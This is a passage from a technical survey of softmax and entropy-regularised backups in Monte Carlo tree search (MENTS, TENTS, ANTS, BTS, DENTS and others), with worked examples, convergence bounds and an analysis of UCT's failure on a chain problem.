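Whether a backup changes its target depends on its weights, not on whether it uses powers or exponentials. With visit shares as weights, the log-sum-exp value in the running example is 0.755 at τ = 0.1. If the search runs another 900 simulations on A and the estimates stay the same, the value rises to 0.796, and it would approach 0.8 for the same reason the power mean does. The three standard softmax operators contain no visit counts, so with the same estimates their values stay at 0.775, 0.813 and 0.703 however long the search runs. A planner that uses one of them, such as the tree-search algorithm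 MENTS with log-sum-exp, has to lower the temperature to recover the maximum.

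## Softmax backups in tree search

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2019) introduced Maximum Entropy for Tree Search (MENTS) in *Maximum Entropy Monte-Carlo Planning*. MENTS was the first tree-search planner to back up log-sum-exp values. It replaces both the search policy and the value backup of UCT.

### How MENTS works

For each action in the tree, MENTS stores a visit count and a soft value Q(s, a), which includes the entropy bonuses that the agent could collect later. Each simulation goes through these steps:

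1. At a state with K actions and N visits so far, the program draws an action at random. Action a has probability (1 − λ) π(a) + λ/K, where π(a) is its Boltzmann probability, proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), and λ = cK / log(N + 1). The designer chooses the exploration constant c.
2. At the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the new state with a rollout or a neural network. It adds a node for that state and sets all its action values to zero.
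3. The action that led to the new state gets the value r + R, where r is its reward and R is the evaluation.
4. For each earlier action on the path, working upwards, the program recalculates Q(s, a) = r + τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s′, b)/τ).

When time runs out, the program recommends the root action with the highest soft value. Xiao and colleagues describe the algorithm for deterministic transitions. Painter and colleagues give a version for random outcomes, which takes the usual average over next states. They also cap λ at 1, since it can otherwise exceed 1 early in the search.

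The sampling rule in step 1 is called E2W (Empirical Exponential Weight). In the running example, with τ = 0.1 and c = 0.1, it picks A 84% of the time, B 13% and C 2.4%. Boltzmann probabilities alone would give C only 0.2%. The weight on uniform sampling, λ, decays slowly, from 0.065 after 100 visits to 0.022 after a million.

Step 4 uses the latest values below each action, as Max-UCT does, but it treats untried actions as worth 0. Suppose a state has three actions and the search has tried only one, with a value of −0.8. At τ = 0.1, the state's soft value is 0.07. If rewards are negative, the soft values of new states are too high until the search has tried all their actions.

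### Sampling in proportion to exp(Q/τ)

E2W comes from a simpler problem that Xiao and colleagues call the softmax bandit. The player must decide how to divide t noisy samples among the actions, and the goal is to estimate the log-sum-exp of the actions' average rewards r(a) rather than to collect as much reward as possible.

Xiao and colleagues measure the squared error of the sum U = Σₐ exp(r(a)/τ). They prove that for any method whose error shrinks like 1/t, there is a problem in which t times the error tends to at least

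(σ²/τ²) [ Σₐ exp(r(a)/τ) ]²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. To reach this limit, the share of samples that go to each action must approach its Boltzmann probability.

A short calculation shows why. If action a gets a share w(a) of the samples, its average reward has variance σ²/(w(a) t). A small error in r(a) changes exp(r(a)/τ) by that error times exp(r(a)/τ)/τ. The variance of the estimated sum is therefore about

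(σ²/(τ² t)) Σₐ exp(r(a)/τ)² / w(a).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is smallest when w(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), as in the Boltzmann distribution, and it then equals the lower bound divided by t. Actions with more influence on the sum should therefore get more samples.

Converting from U to the soft value gives a smallest possible variance of σ²/t. The average of t samples of a single action has the same variance, so combining several actions need not increase the variance in the long run. In the running example at τ = 0.1, dividing the samples equally among the actions would make the variance 2.4 times as large.

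The player doesn't know the true averages, so E2W uses the current estimates. The uniform part guards against unlucky early samples, which can make a good action's estimate so low that its Boltzmann probability is almost zero. Because this part fades, the sample shares still approach the Boltzmann probabilities, and Xiao and colleagues prove that E2W reaches the lower bound.

### How fast MENTS finds the best action

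In the full tree, Xiao and colleagues prove that for large enough t the probability of recommending the wrong root action after t simulations is at most

C t exp( −t / (C′ (log t)³) )

where C and C′ are constants that depend on the problem. This is almost an exponential decrease. If both constants were 1, the bound would exceed 1 until about 5,500 simulations, then fall to 0.03 at 10,000 and 0.00002 at 20,000. The corresponding result for UCT falls only like a power of t.

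UCT and E2W differ in how often they try actions that look bad. The probability that an average of n independent returns is wrong by a given amount falls exponentially with n. UCT tries an inferior action a number of times proportional to ln t, so its error probability falls only polynomially, since exp(−k ln t) = t^(−k). E2W tries every action at least about ct/log t times, so its error probability falls almost exponentially. With c = 0.1, even an action that looks hopeless gets more than 100 of the first 10,000 visits under E2W, compared with 44 for action C under UCT.

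This fast rate doesn't require the log-sum-exp backup. Painter and colleagues prove an exponential bound at any temperature for BTS, which combines the same kind of sampling with a maximum backup. The theorem for MENTS is therefore better evidence for its search policy than for its backup.

The comparison with UCT also depends on which action counts as correct. A reviewer of *Maximum Entropy Monte-Carlo Planning* (2019) objected, in the reviews NeurIPS published, that the two planners optimise different objectives. In the theorem, the correct action is the one with the highest soft value, which may not be the one that earns the most reward. The reviewer also asked for tests at different temperatures (τ), because τ can change which action is best. Xiao and colleagues' answer is to choose τ small enough that the action that earns the most reward also has the highest soft value.

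Even then, the theorem concerns the choice of action, and MENTS still doesn't converge to the optimal value. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment on random trees, MENTS's estimates of the soft value became accurate much sooner than UCT's estimates of the optimal value. The experiment therefore compares progress towards two different targets.

### How the gap grows with depth

At a single node, log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most τ log K. Each level of decisions can add this much again, discounted by its depth. With D levels, the root's soft value exceeds the optimal value by at most

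τ log K · (1 + γ + … + γ^(D−1)).

With four actions and τ = 0.1, one level adds at most 0.139 to the value, and ten undiscounted levels add at most 1.39. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the ten-level bound is larger than their entire range. With γ = 0.9, ten levels add at most 0.90.

Without discounting or chance, the nested logarithms and exponentials cancel, and the root's soft value becomes

τ log Σ exp(G/τ)

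where the sum runs over all complete sequences of actions and G is a sequence's total reward. Ten levels with four actions each have about a million sequences. If all of them earn the same return, the soft value exceeds that return by the full 1.39.

A soft value therefore depends on the number of good sequences as well as on the best one. Suppose two root actions are each followed by three more choices among four actions, which makes 64 continuations. After the first root action, one continuation gives a reward of 0.9 and the rest give 0. After the second, all 64 give 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the soft values are 0.901 and 0.916, so MENTS eventually ranks the second action higher. At τ = 0.09, it ranks the first higher.

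By this bound, the levels below the root can raise an inferior action's value by at most (D − 1) τ log K, so the best root action keeps the highest value if that amount is less than its lead Δ over the second best. With ten undiscounted levels, four actions and Δ = 0.05, any τ below 0.004 is low enough. A calculation for a single node would allow 0.036, nine times as much. Painter and colleagues' theorem for MENTS requires τ to be at most Δ/(3D log K), or 0.0012 with the same numbers, but its Δ is the smallest nonzero gap between two actions anywhere in the problem.

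Such temperatures remove most of the exploration that the Boltzmann probabilities are meant to provide. At τ = 0.004, an action 0.05 below the best gets about four millionths of the best action's weight, so the search tries it almost only through the uniform part. Xiao and colleagues' bound on the error of a node's soft value also weakens at low temperatures, because its exponent contains τ². If the temperature is ten times lower, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many visits.

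### Other penalties: RENTS and TENTS

Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, extended MENTS to a whole family of backups. They subtract a penalty Ω(π) from the expected action value and define the state's value as the best result any policy π can achieve:

V = max over π of [ Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − τ Ω(π) ].

The policy that achieves this maximum replaces the Boltzmann probabilities in step 1 of MENTS. The penalty must be strongly convex, which guarantees that only one policy achieves the maximum. Every backup of this kind is a non-expansion, and Dam and colleagues prove that all of them have an almost exponential bound like the one for MENTS. As with MENTS, the bound concerns the best action under the penalised objective.

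The table gives the three cases studied. RENTS uses the relative entropy between the new policy and an earlier one, π₀. TENTS uses Tsallis entropy, which depends on squared probabilities instead of logarithms.

| Planner | Penalty Ω(π) | State value | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENTS | Σ π(a) log π(a) | τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ) | proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ) |
| RENTS | Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)) | τ log Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) | proportional to π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) |
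| TENTS | ½ (Σ π(a)² − 1) | (τ/2) [ 1 + Σ_S (q(a)² − κ²) ] | max(q(a) − κ, 0) |

In the last row, q(a) = Q(a)/τ, S is the set of actions with positive probability, and κ = (Σ_S q(a) − 1)/|S|. To find S, the program sorts the actions from best to worst. The i-th action, with scaled value qᵢ, belongs to S if 1 + i qᵢ is greater than q₁ + … + qᵢ.

In the running example at τ = 0.5, the values of q are 1.6, 1.2 and 0.4. B passes the test because 1 + 2 × 1.2 = 3.4 is greater than 2.8, but C fails because 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2 is less than 3.2. Therefore κ = 0.9, and the policy picks A 70% of the time, B 30% and C never. The state's value is 0.845, compared with 1.139 for log-sum-exp. At τ = 0.1, B also fails the test, and the value equals the maximum, 0.8.

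TENTS can assign zero probability to bad actions because its Tsallis entropy bonus has a finite slope at zero probability. Ordinary entropy has an infinite slope there, so every action gets some probability, however bad it is. With Tsallis entropy, any action whose value is more than τ below the best gets none. The search still tries such actions occasionally through the uniform part of the sampling rule, so it can correct an estimate that was too low by chance.

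*Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both policies as members of a family with parameter q (unrelated to the q(a) above). The policy approaches the Boltzmann policy as q approaches 1, equals the sparse policy of TENTS at q = 2, and approaches always choosing the best action as q becomes large.

The range of each penalty limits how far the backup can be from the maximum. In the next table, m is the smallest probability in π₀, and the last column assumes that π₀ is uniform.

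| Planner | Position relative to the maximum | Largest gap at one node | Four actions, τ = 0.1, ten undiscounted levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENTS | above | τ log K | 1.39 |
| RENTS | below | τ log(1/m) | 1.39 |
| TENTS | above | τ (K − 1)/(2K) | 0.375 |

The gap for TENTS is at most τ/2 per level, however many actions there are. In Dam and colleagues' tests on random trees at τ = 0.1, the root value from TENTS ended up very close to the true optimum, while those from MENTS and RENTS were considerably further away.

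These bounds differ from the published ones in two ways. The corollaries in *Convex Regularization*, which Dam and colleagues repeat in their 2022 paper, place the errors of MENTS and TENTS below the optimum, but both backups lie above it. For RENTS, the corollaries give the largest gap as τ (log(1/m) − log K). This formula gives zero when π₀ is uniform, but RENTS then computes mellowmax, which can fall up to τ log K below the maximum. So the claim that RENTS has a smaller error bound than MENTS doesn't hold.

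The RENTS formula, applied literally, makes the policy sharper over time if each new policy serves as π₀ for the next update. In the running example, starting from a uniform policy with τ = 0.1 and fixed estimates, the first three backups are 0.703, 0.789 and 0.798. The results on random trees suggest that this sharpening had little effect in practice.

Dam and colleagues also argue from bounds on the planners' regret that TENTS has an advantage when there are many actions. But if values lie between 0 and 1, regret after n simulations cannot exceed n. The bound for MENTS includes the term nK/τ, which is 40n with four actions at τ = 0.1. The bound for TENTS includes n|S|/2, which reaches n once two actions have positive probability. The bounds on the value gap are much better evidence for TENTS.

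### Adapting the temperature

A good temperature depends on the size of the rewards and can change within a single task. *Planning and Learning Using Adaptive Entropy Tree Search* (Kozakowski, Pacek and Miłoś, 2021) introduces ANTS, a planner for which the designer chooses an average entropy instead of a temperature. ANTS then searches for the temperature at which the policies in the tree have that entropy on average.

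Entropy is easier to interpret than temperature because its exponential is roughly the number of actions to which the policy gives substantial probability. In the running example at τ = 0.1, the entropy is 0.38, and exp(0.38) is about 1.5 actions. If all the values were 100 times as large, the same entropy target would produce a temperature of 10 and the same policy.

ANTS starts with a high temperature and adjusts it each time it completes a fixed number of simulations. It smooths the changes, then recalculates all the values in the tree at the new temperature. The temperature doesn't have to approach zero, so the backup can stay biased permanently. Kozakowski and colleagues prove that E2W keeps its fast convergence in the softmax bandit if the temperature settles, but they don't prove this for a whole tree.

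They also changed the backup to log-sum-exp minus τ times the maximum possible entropy. For Shannon entropy, this is mellowmax. With plain log-sum-exp, they had found that the planner kept extending the same path because each new level added another entropy bonus. They argue that the subtraction doesn't change the best policy, but this holds only if all paths contain the same number of decisions, because mellowmax favours paths that end early.

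The third change is to the initial values of actions at a new node, and it had the largest effect when Kozakowski and colleagues removed features one at a time. When MENTS uses a neural network, it sets these values to the logarithms of the network's action probabilities. The logarithms reflect only the differences between actions, so a state with action values of 10 and 9 gets the same initial values as a state with 1 and 0. ANTS uses the network's action values directly, so the planner can tell that the first state is better. Removing the entropy subtraction had a smaller effect, which appeared only in the median score.

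Kozakowski and colleagues tested how sensitive ANTS is to its settings by running it on 21 Atari games with a range of entropy targets, then with a range of fixed temperatures. The variance in scores was about half as large when they set the entropy target instead of the temperature. With Tsallis entropy, it was less than an eighth as large.

### Weighting by visits

Softmax MCTS keeps the visit counts that MENTS leaves out of its backup. Li and Lim (2020), in *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search*, define a state's value as

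V = Σₐ n(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) Q(a) / Σₐ n(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

where n(a) is the number of times the search has tried action a. The temperature falls as visits to the state accumulate. At first it is so high that the formula gives UCT's mean, and later the best action dominates. With the running example's visit counts, the value is 0.68 at a very high temperature, 0.730 at τ = 0.5 and 0.787 at τ = 0.1. It always lies between the visit-weighted mean and the maximum.

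This backup can therefore reach the optimal value if visits concentrate on the best action, as in UCT, or if the temperature approaches zero. Li and Lim describe the temperature schedule by six numbers and tune these automatically, judging each candidate by its win rate over 400 games of Go against the mean backup. They don't prove convergence or give a formula for the best schedule.

The two best temperature schedules for 9 × 9 Go both fall to about 0.33 after 1,000 visits, but by 5,000 visits one has reached 0.033 while the other is still at 0.28. In separate test games, they won 56% and 58% against the mean backup, so performance doesn't seem to depend on one exact schedule.

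Monte Carlo Softmax Search, a related planner for shogi, backs up the Boltzmann average without visit counts. Its first version used one temperature for both choosing moves and backing up values, so a temperature that encouraged exploration also gave weight to poor moves in the backed-up value. In *Learning Position Evaluation Functions Used in Monte Carlo Softmax Search*, Igarashi, Morioka and Yamamoto (2019) separated move selection from backup. They recommend a low backup temperature for finding the best line of play but leave the search policy to the designer. They keep the softmax because it makes the root value a smooth function of the evaluation function's parameters, which helps in training the evaluation function.

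### What smoothness buys

Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2019) describe SmoothCruiser, a planning algorithm whose smooth backup can reduce the number of simulator calls, in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*. The algorithm is designed to estimate one state's soft value to within ε, however many states the problem has.

Without smoothness, a simple method estimates every action value to within ε at every level. This takes about 1/ε² samples per level, and the number of levels grows like log(1/ε). Multiplying the sample counts across levels gives a total of (1/ε) raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε), which grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε. If the backup were a fixed average over actions, ordinary rollouts would need only about 1/ε² samples in total, because errors in the individual actions would average out.

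Log-sum-exp is curved, but over short distances it is almost a straight line. If the estimates are off by d, a linear approximation around them misses the true soft value by an amount proportional to d²/τ. Estimates accurate to about √ε are therefore enough for a final error of about ε. SmoothCruiser uses this as follows:

1. It makes rough estimates of the action values, accurate to about √ε.
2. It draws one action from the Boltzmann probabilities π of those estimates.
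3. It simulates that action once, receives a reward r and a next state s′, and estimates V(s′) by the same procedure.
4. It returns r + γV(s′) + τH(π), where H(π) is the entropy of π.

On average, the last step gives the linear approximation at the true action values. Suppose the rough estimates in the running example are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.2 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. At τ = 0.1, putting them straight into log-sum-exp gives 0.782, which is 0.031 below the correct 0.813. The linear approximation is 0.008 too low. Halving the errors in the estimates reduces these errors to 0.018 and 0.002. This method doesn't work for the maximum because its slope jumps where one action overtakes another.

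The rough estimates take about 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². The next round takes 1/√ε, the one after that 1/ε^(1/4), and the product of all these factors stays below 1/ε². The top level averages about 1/ε² of these nested estimates, so the total is about 1/ε⁴ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent of 4 doesn't depend on γ, whereas the lower bound that Grill and colleagues cite for the ordinary optimal value has exponent 1/log(1/γ), which is 9.5 at γ = 0.9 and 99.5 at γ = 0.99.

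SmoothCruiser can beat this lower bound only because it estimates the soft value instead of the optimal value. The soft value can exceed the optimal value by up to τ log K/(1 − γ), so getting within ε of the optimal value requires a temperature τ proportional to ε. But the linear shortcut applies only when ε is below τ(1 − √γ)/K. With τ that small, ε is never below this threshold, and the number of samples again grows faster than any polynomial.

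SmoothCruiser's constants are also too large for practical use. With four actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, its first round of estimates alone takes more than 10⁸/ε² samples per action. Grill and colleagues call the algorithm impractical in most situations and present it as an explanation of why entropy makes planning easier.

They also wrote that no known algorithm had a polynomial guarantee for the ordinary optimal value. *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations* (Beck, Jentzen and colleagues, 2023) has since presented one. Its method uses the maximum and writes the result of many rounds of value iteration as a sum of the changes between rounds. Later changes are small, so a few samples are enough to estimate them. A polynomial guarantee therefore no longer requires a smooth backup, though the exponent depends on the number of actions and the discount factor.

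Smoothing still has an advantage when actions are continuous. A planner can't compare infinitely many actions to find the maximum, but it can estimate the average over actions in mellowmax by sampling some of them. Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang (2025) use this sampling approach in *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo*. Taking the logarithm of a sampled average gives a biased estimate, with which their method needs more than polynomially many samples. A randomised correction removes the bias and makes the expected number of samples polynomial, regardless of the number of actions. In their experiments, however, the corrected version sometimes became numerically unstable as the number of rounds grew, while the biased version remained stable.

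## How the backup affects exploration

The search policy selects the action a simulation tries next, and the backup computes the value a state passes up the tree. A designer can choose them separately, but each affects the other. The search policy determines the visit counts, which are the weights in the mean and the power mean. The backup determines an action's estimated value one level up, and therefore how often the search returns to that action. MENTS links the two more closely by using a single temperature for both.

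### The effect of one exploratory trial

Suppose the state in the running example has a fourth action, D, which the search tries once after the first 100 simulations. The table gives the state's value before the trial and after a return of 0 or 1. For log-sum-exp, τ is 0.1 and D's value before the trial is 0, as it is in MENTS.

| Backup | Before | D returns 0 | D returns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.683 |
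| Power mean, p = 2 | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.708 |
| Power mean, p = 10 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| Maximum | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.813 | 0.813 | 1.014 |

Under the mean backup, the failed trial lowers the state's value, although the agent would never have to choose D. If the search tries many poor actions in a branch, the branch looks poor, and UCT returns to it less often. Under the maximum backup, the failure has no effect, but a single lucky return raises the value to 1, and UCT visits the branch more often until further tries of D correct the estimate. Dam and colleagues call the mean update "safe but slow" and the maximum update "greedy but misleading", and place the power mean between them. At p = 10, a failure barely lowers the value, and a lucky return raises it by 0.010, compared with 0.200 under the maximum.

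A lucky return raises log-sum-exp much as it raises the maximum, but log-sum-exp also increases with the number of actions. At τ = 0.1, a state with ten actions each worth 0.6 gets a value of 0.830. This is higher than the 0.813 in the running example, even though the best action there is worth 0.8.

With a mean backup, exploration must also fade over time. Painter and colleagues describe a state with two actions, worth 0 and 2, where the search samples actions with Boltzmann probabilities at temperature τ = 1. It picks the better action 88% of the time, so the mean approaches 1.76 however long the search runs. If another action one level up is worth 1.9, the planner will always prefer that action. Painter and colleagues prove that, for every fixed temperature, there is a problem where Boltzmann sampling with a mean backup keeps recommending the wrong action. Lowering the temperature towards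 zero removes the error, and a maximum backup would avoid it at any temperature.

The same error occurs when a planner averages with probabilities chosen in advance. In an example from *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), going left gives a reward of 1, while going right leads to a choice between −3 and 2. With a uniform average, going right has a value of −0.5, so the planner goes left. The paper's algorithm recalculates the policy at each state before averaging, and goes right with 98.4% probability.

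### Cumulative and simple regret

How much a planner should explore depends on which losses count. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare two measures for a single decision. If action a is worth Q(a) and the best is worth Q∗, they are

cumulative regret = Σ over all n tries of (Q∗ − Q(action tried))

simple regret = Q∗ − Q(action finally recommended).

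In the running example, if the estimates are exact, the cumulative regret is 30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6 = 12. The simple regret is zero, because the planner recommends A.

Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference between cumulative and simple regret with product tests. In a medical trial for a severe disease, every patient who gets the wrong treatment is a loss, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company that tests several creams before selling one cares mainly about how good the chosen cream is. Planning in a simulator resembles the second case, since a bad simulated move takes the same computing time as a good one. Computer Go led them to study simple regret. When an agent learns by acting in the real world, however, the mistakes it makes while learning also matter.

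The two aims conflict. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, summarises Bubeck and colleagues' main theorem as

simple regret ≥ exp(−C × cumulative regret)

for some constant C > 0. The cumulative regret of UCB1, the bandit rule inside UCT, grows like ln n, so its simple regret can't fall faster than some power of n. Uniform sampling has a cumulative regret proportional to n, and its simple regret falls exponentially.

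The proof relies on the chance that unlucky samples make the best action look bad. If the best action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, the probability that every try returns 0 is about 0.028 for ten tries and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a hundred. The same effect makes UCT's error probability fall more slowly than that of MENTS, as described earlier.

This comparison holds when the number of samples, n, is large. With 20 actions and a gap of 0.1 between the best action and the others, Bubeck and colleagues' bound for uniform sampling falls like exp(−n/2,000), so it is still too loose to be useful after a few hundred samples. They show that rules designed for low cumulative regret can also have lower simple regret than uniform sampling at moderate budgets.

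If the planner backs up means, cumulative regret also matters because it lowers the value estimates. The mean at a node falls short of the best action's value by exactly the cumulative regret divided by the number of visits, which is 12/100 = 0.12 in the running example. Only simple regret matters at the root, but the root's estimates depend on the values of the states below, which a mean backup estimates accurately only if the cumulative regret per visit is low. UCT's cautious search policy therefore suits its mean backup. A planner that backs up maxima can explore more widely without lowering its estimates.

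### Why UCT fails on the chain

This caution can make the agent miss the best plan in the chain of ten states from the start of the report. In state d, the agent can stop and receive a reward of (10 − d)/10 or move on. If moving on from the tenth state gives a reward of 1 instead of 0.5, the best plan is to move on ten times, but stopping in the first state already gives 0.9.

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, devised this problem to expose a weakness of UCT. Until a simulation reaches the end, moving on from any state has never paid as much as stopping there, and the difference is at least 0.1. UCT moves on only if the exploration bonus makes up for this difference. With an exploration constant of √2, N visits to a state and n earlier moves onwards from it, this requires

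√(2 ln N) · (1/√n − 1/√(N − n)) ≥ 1/10.

Dropping the second fraction simplifies the condition to N ≥ exp(n/200). Each of the n moves onwards is a visit to the next state, so each step from the end of the chain back towards its start applies another exponential to the number of visits required. Coquelin and Munos concluded that for D states, UCT needs a number of simulations given by D − 1 nested exponentials.

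Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found an oversight in that proof. The simpler condition is very weak when n is small. At n = 10, for example, it only requires N to be at least 1.05. They repaired the proof by showing that each state also needs at least twice as many visits as the next one, so the counts eventually become large enough for the exponentials to dominate.

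Their general formula is too weak to guarantee any exponentials for ten states. But solving the full inequality for one state at a time, starting from the end, gives these minimum numbers of visits before a simulation first reaches the reward of 1:

| State | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 39 | 101 | 306 | 1,358 | about 36,600 | over 10⁷⁹ |

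Choosing at random would reach the end once in 1,024 simulations on average. The calculation assumes that UCT tries stopping first in each new state and doesn't mark finished branches as solved. Marking them as solved would prevent the problem.

AlphaZero's bonus grows faster with N, which helps on short chains. With equal prior probabilities for both actions and a bonus of 2√N/(n + 1), the same calculation gives a minimum of about 280,000 simulations. Orseau and Munos prove that this minimum still grows doubly exponentially with the chain's length. In practice, a trained network might give moving on a higher prior probability.

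Coquelin and Munos attribute the failure to UCT's score, which isn't a true upper bound on a state's value while the search is still improving. One of their alternatives, Flat-UCB, calculates an upper bound for each leaf of the tree and backs up the maximum of those bounds. A promising leaf then keeps its full influence at the root, however poor the other leaves in its branch are. However, the search may have to examine all 2^D leaves. Even so, Grill, Valko and Munos (2016) note in *Blazing the trails before beating the path* that UCT can do much worse than uniform sampling when a narrow optimal path lies in a branch that looks poor.

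Finding the reward isn't enough if the planner then averages it away. Suppose the search tries both actions equally often in every state, so it does reach the end regularly. In the long run, the backups give these values for moving on from the first state, where stopping is worth 0.9:

| Mean | p = 2 | p = 10 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1 |

Only the maximum leads to the right decision. The power mean would need an order of about 60 to do so, because only one in 512 simulations that move on from the first state reaches the end. In Painter and colleagues' experiments, UCT never achieved more than 0.9 on this chain with any exploration constant they tried.

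### Why more search doesn't help MENTS

At τ = 1, MENTS quickly finds the reward of 1 because the entropy bonus raises the value of moving on before any simulation has reached the end. Once the soft values settle, moving on from the first state has a soft value of 2.81, compared with 0.9 for stopping, and about one simulation in seven reaches the end.

In the original example, where the final reward is 0.5, the soft value falls only to 2.74 because most of it comes from the entropy bonuses. MENTS therefore recommends moving on in every state, and the agent gets 0.5 instead of 0.9. The simple regret stays at 0.4 however long the search runs. Painter and colleagues use this case to prove that MENTS is not consistent.

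Lowering the temperature can correct the recommendation. On this chain, the actions in the first state are ranked correctly when τ is below about 0.139. In Painter and colleagues' runs, MENTS recommended the wrong plan at τ = 0.15 and the right one at τ = 0.1. A designer who doesn't know the action values can't calculate the exact threshold and has to rely on the general condition from the previous section, τ ≤ Δ/(3H log K). With a smallest gap Δ of 0.1, H = 10 decisions and K = 2 actions, the limit is about 0.005. Keeping the actions in the right order only requires τ to be below three times this limit, but that is still about a tenth of the chain's actual threshold.

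A temperature this low again leaves exploration almost entirely to the uniform part of the sampling rule. On the chain with a final reward of 1, until a simulation reaches the end, moving on from the first state looks 0.1 worse than stopping there. At the temperature limit of 0.005, the Boltzmann weight for moving on is then on the order of a billionth of the weight for stopping.

Uniform sampling can be enough to reach the end of a ten-state chain. With 20 states, random choices reach the end only once in about a million simulations, and Painter and colleagues found that more uniform sampling seemed to make it harder for MENTS to reach it. Their ten-state results already show a conflict between finding the reward and recommending the right plan. At a temperature of τ = 0.15, MENTS found the reward of 1 on one chain but recommended the wrong plan on the other. At τ = 0.1, it recommended the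 right plan on the second chain but had trouble finding the reward on the first without extra uniform sampling.

### Boltzmann search with a maximum backup

Painter and colleagues' remedy is to keep the random search policy and drop the soft values. Boltzmann Tree Search (BTS) samples actions as MENTS does, mixing Boltzmann probabilities with uniform ones, but backs up the maximum:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a).

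It recommends the root action with the highest Q. The temperature affects which actions the search tries, but it doesn't appear in the backup.

On the chain with a final reward of 0.5, BTS recommended stopping at every setting that Painter and colleagues tried. On the other chain, it has to reach the final reward by chance. If the search has already found all the stopping rewards and the uniform part is small, about one simulation in 1,600 reaches the end at τ = 1, and one in 270,000 at τ = 0.1. But one success is enough, since the maximum backs up the value of 1 to the root in the same simulation. With 20 states and τ = 1, the chance falls to about one in 1.7 million, and BTS didn't find the final reward in their tests.

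Decaying Entropy Tree Search (DENTS) adds an entropy bonus to the search policy only. Each node stores an ordinary value, backed up by the maximum, and a separate estimate of the total entropy of the search policy from there on. The Boltzmann part of the sampling rule is proportional to

exp( [Q(s, a) + β(N) H(s, a)] / τ )

where H(s, a) is the expected entropy after action a, and β(N) is a weight that usually falls as visits accumulate. If β is always zero, the algorithm is BTS. If β stays equal to τ, its search closely imitates that of MENTS, but its recommendations still use the ordinary values.

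Suppose moving on from the first state has an estimated value of 0.8, and the search chooses uniformly in all later states. The expected entropy ahead is then about 1.38. With β = 0.5 and τ = 1, the bonus raises the sampling score of moving on to 1.49, while stopping keeps its score of 0.9. The search therefore moves on 64% of the time instead of 48%. The stored value remains 0.8, so the bonus can't bias the final decision.

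DENTS also solved the 20-state chain, with τ = 0.5, a large initial β of 10 and very little uniform sampling. Painter and colleagues then imitated MENTS by keeping β equal to τ. They report that this version always recommended the best plan, worth 0.95, on the 20-state chain with a final reward of 0.5. Log-sum-exp values can therefore guide exploration without causing the wrong recommendation, as long as the planner doesn't use them for its final choice.

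### The consistency theorem and its limits

Painter and colleagues prove that for BTS at any fixed temperature, and for DENTS with any bounded β, the expected simple regret after n simulations is at most

C exp(−kn)

for some positive constants C and k. The proof has four steps:

1. The values and entropy bonuses stay within a bounded range, so every action at every node always has at least some minimum probability of being tried.
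2. Every node therefore gets a number of visits proportional to n, except with exponentially small probability.
3. Values are exact at the maximum depth. At each level above, averages over chance outcomes have exponentially rare errors, and the maximum never increases the largest error because it is a non-expansion.
4. Once the estimates at the root are within half the smallest gap of the true values, the planner recommends the best action.

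As with Max-UCT, the visits don't have to concentrate on the best action. MENTS would also pass step 3, but its estimates would converge to the soft values.

The theorem doesn't give the size of its constants. On the ten-state chain at τ = 1, the proof guarantees that each action gets at least 27% of the tries, and therefore that the end of the chain gets at least two simulations in a million. At τ = 0.1, the guaranteed share for the end of the chain falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The true share is much larger and the planner is still consistent, but the guarantee has no practical value at that temperature.

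The theorem also doesn't rule out large errors early in the search, when the maximum overestimates most. Wide exploration increases the overestimate because it spreads the simulations over more actions. If 30 simulations are divided equally among three equally good actions, and each return has a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum is too high by 0.13 on average.

Another strong assumption is that values at the maximum depth are exact. In Go, the search never gets near the end of most games and has to use a neural network's evaluations. Revisiting a position doesn't reduce the network's error, and the maximum tends to select positions the network overrates. Painter and colleagues therefore switched to average returns for Go, and this version played better. With average returns, the temperature has to fall towards zero. They prove that this version is consistent but give no convergence rate.

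Boltzmann sampling also ignores how noisy each action's returns are, as Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance Driven Exploration*. In their example, the best of three actions pays 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so it is worth 0.60. The other two are worth 0.59 and 0.56, with almost no noise. After each action has been tried 40 times, the best one happens to average only 0.42. Boltzmann sampling at τ = 0.1 would give it less than a tenth of the next tries, although it is the only action whose value is still very uncertain.

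Luong and colleagues instead sample the action with the highest value of

w(a)² σ(a)² / [ n(a) (n(a) + 1) ]

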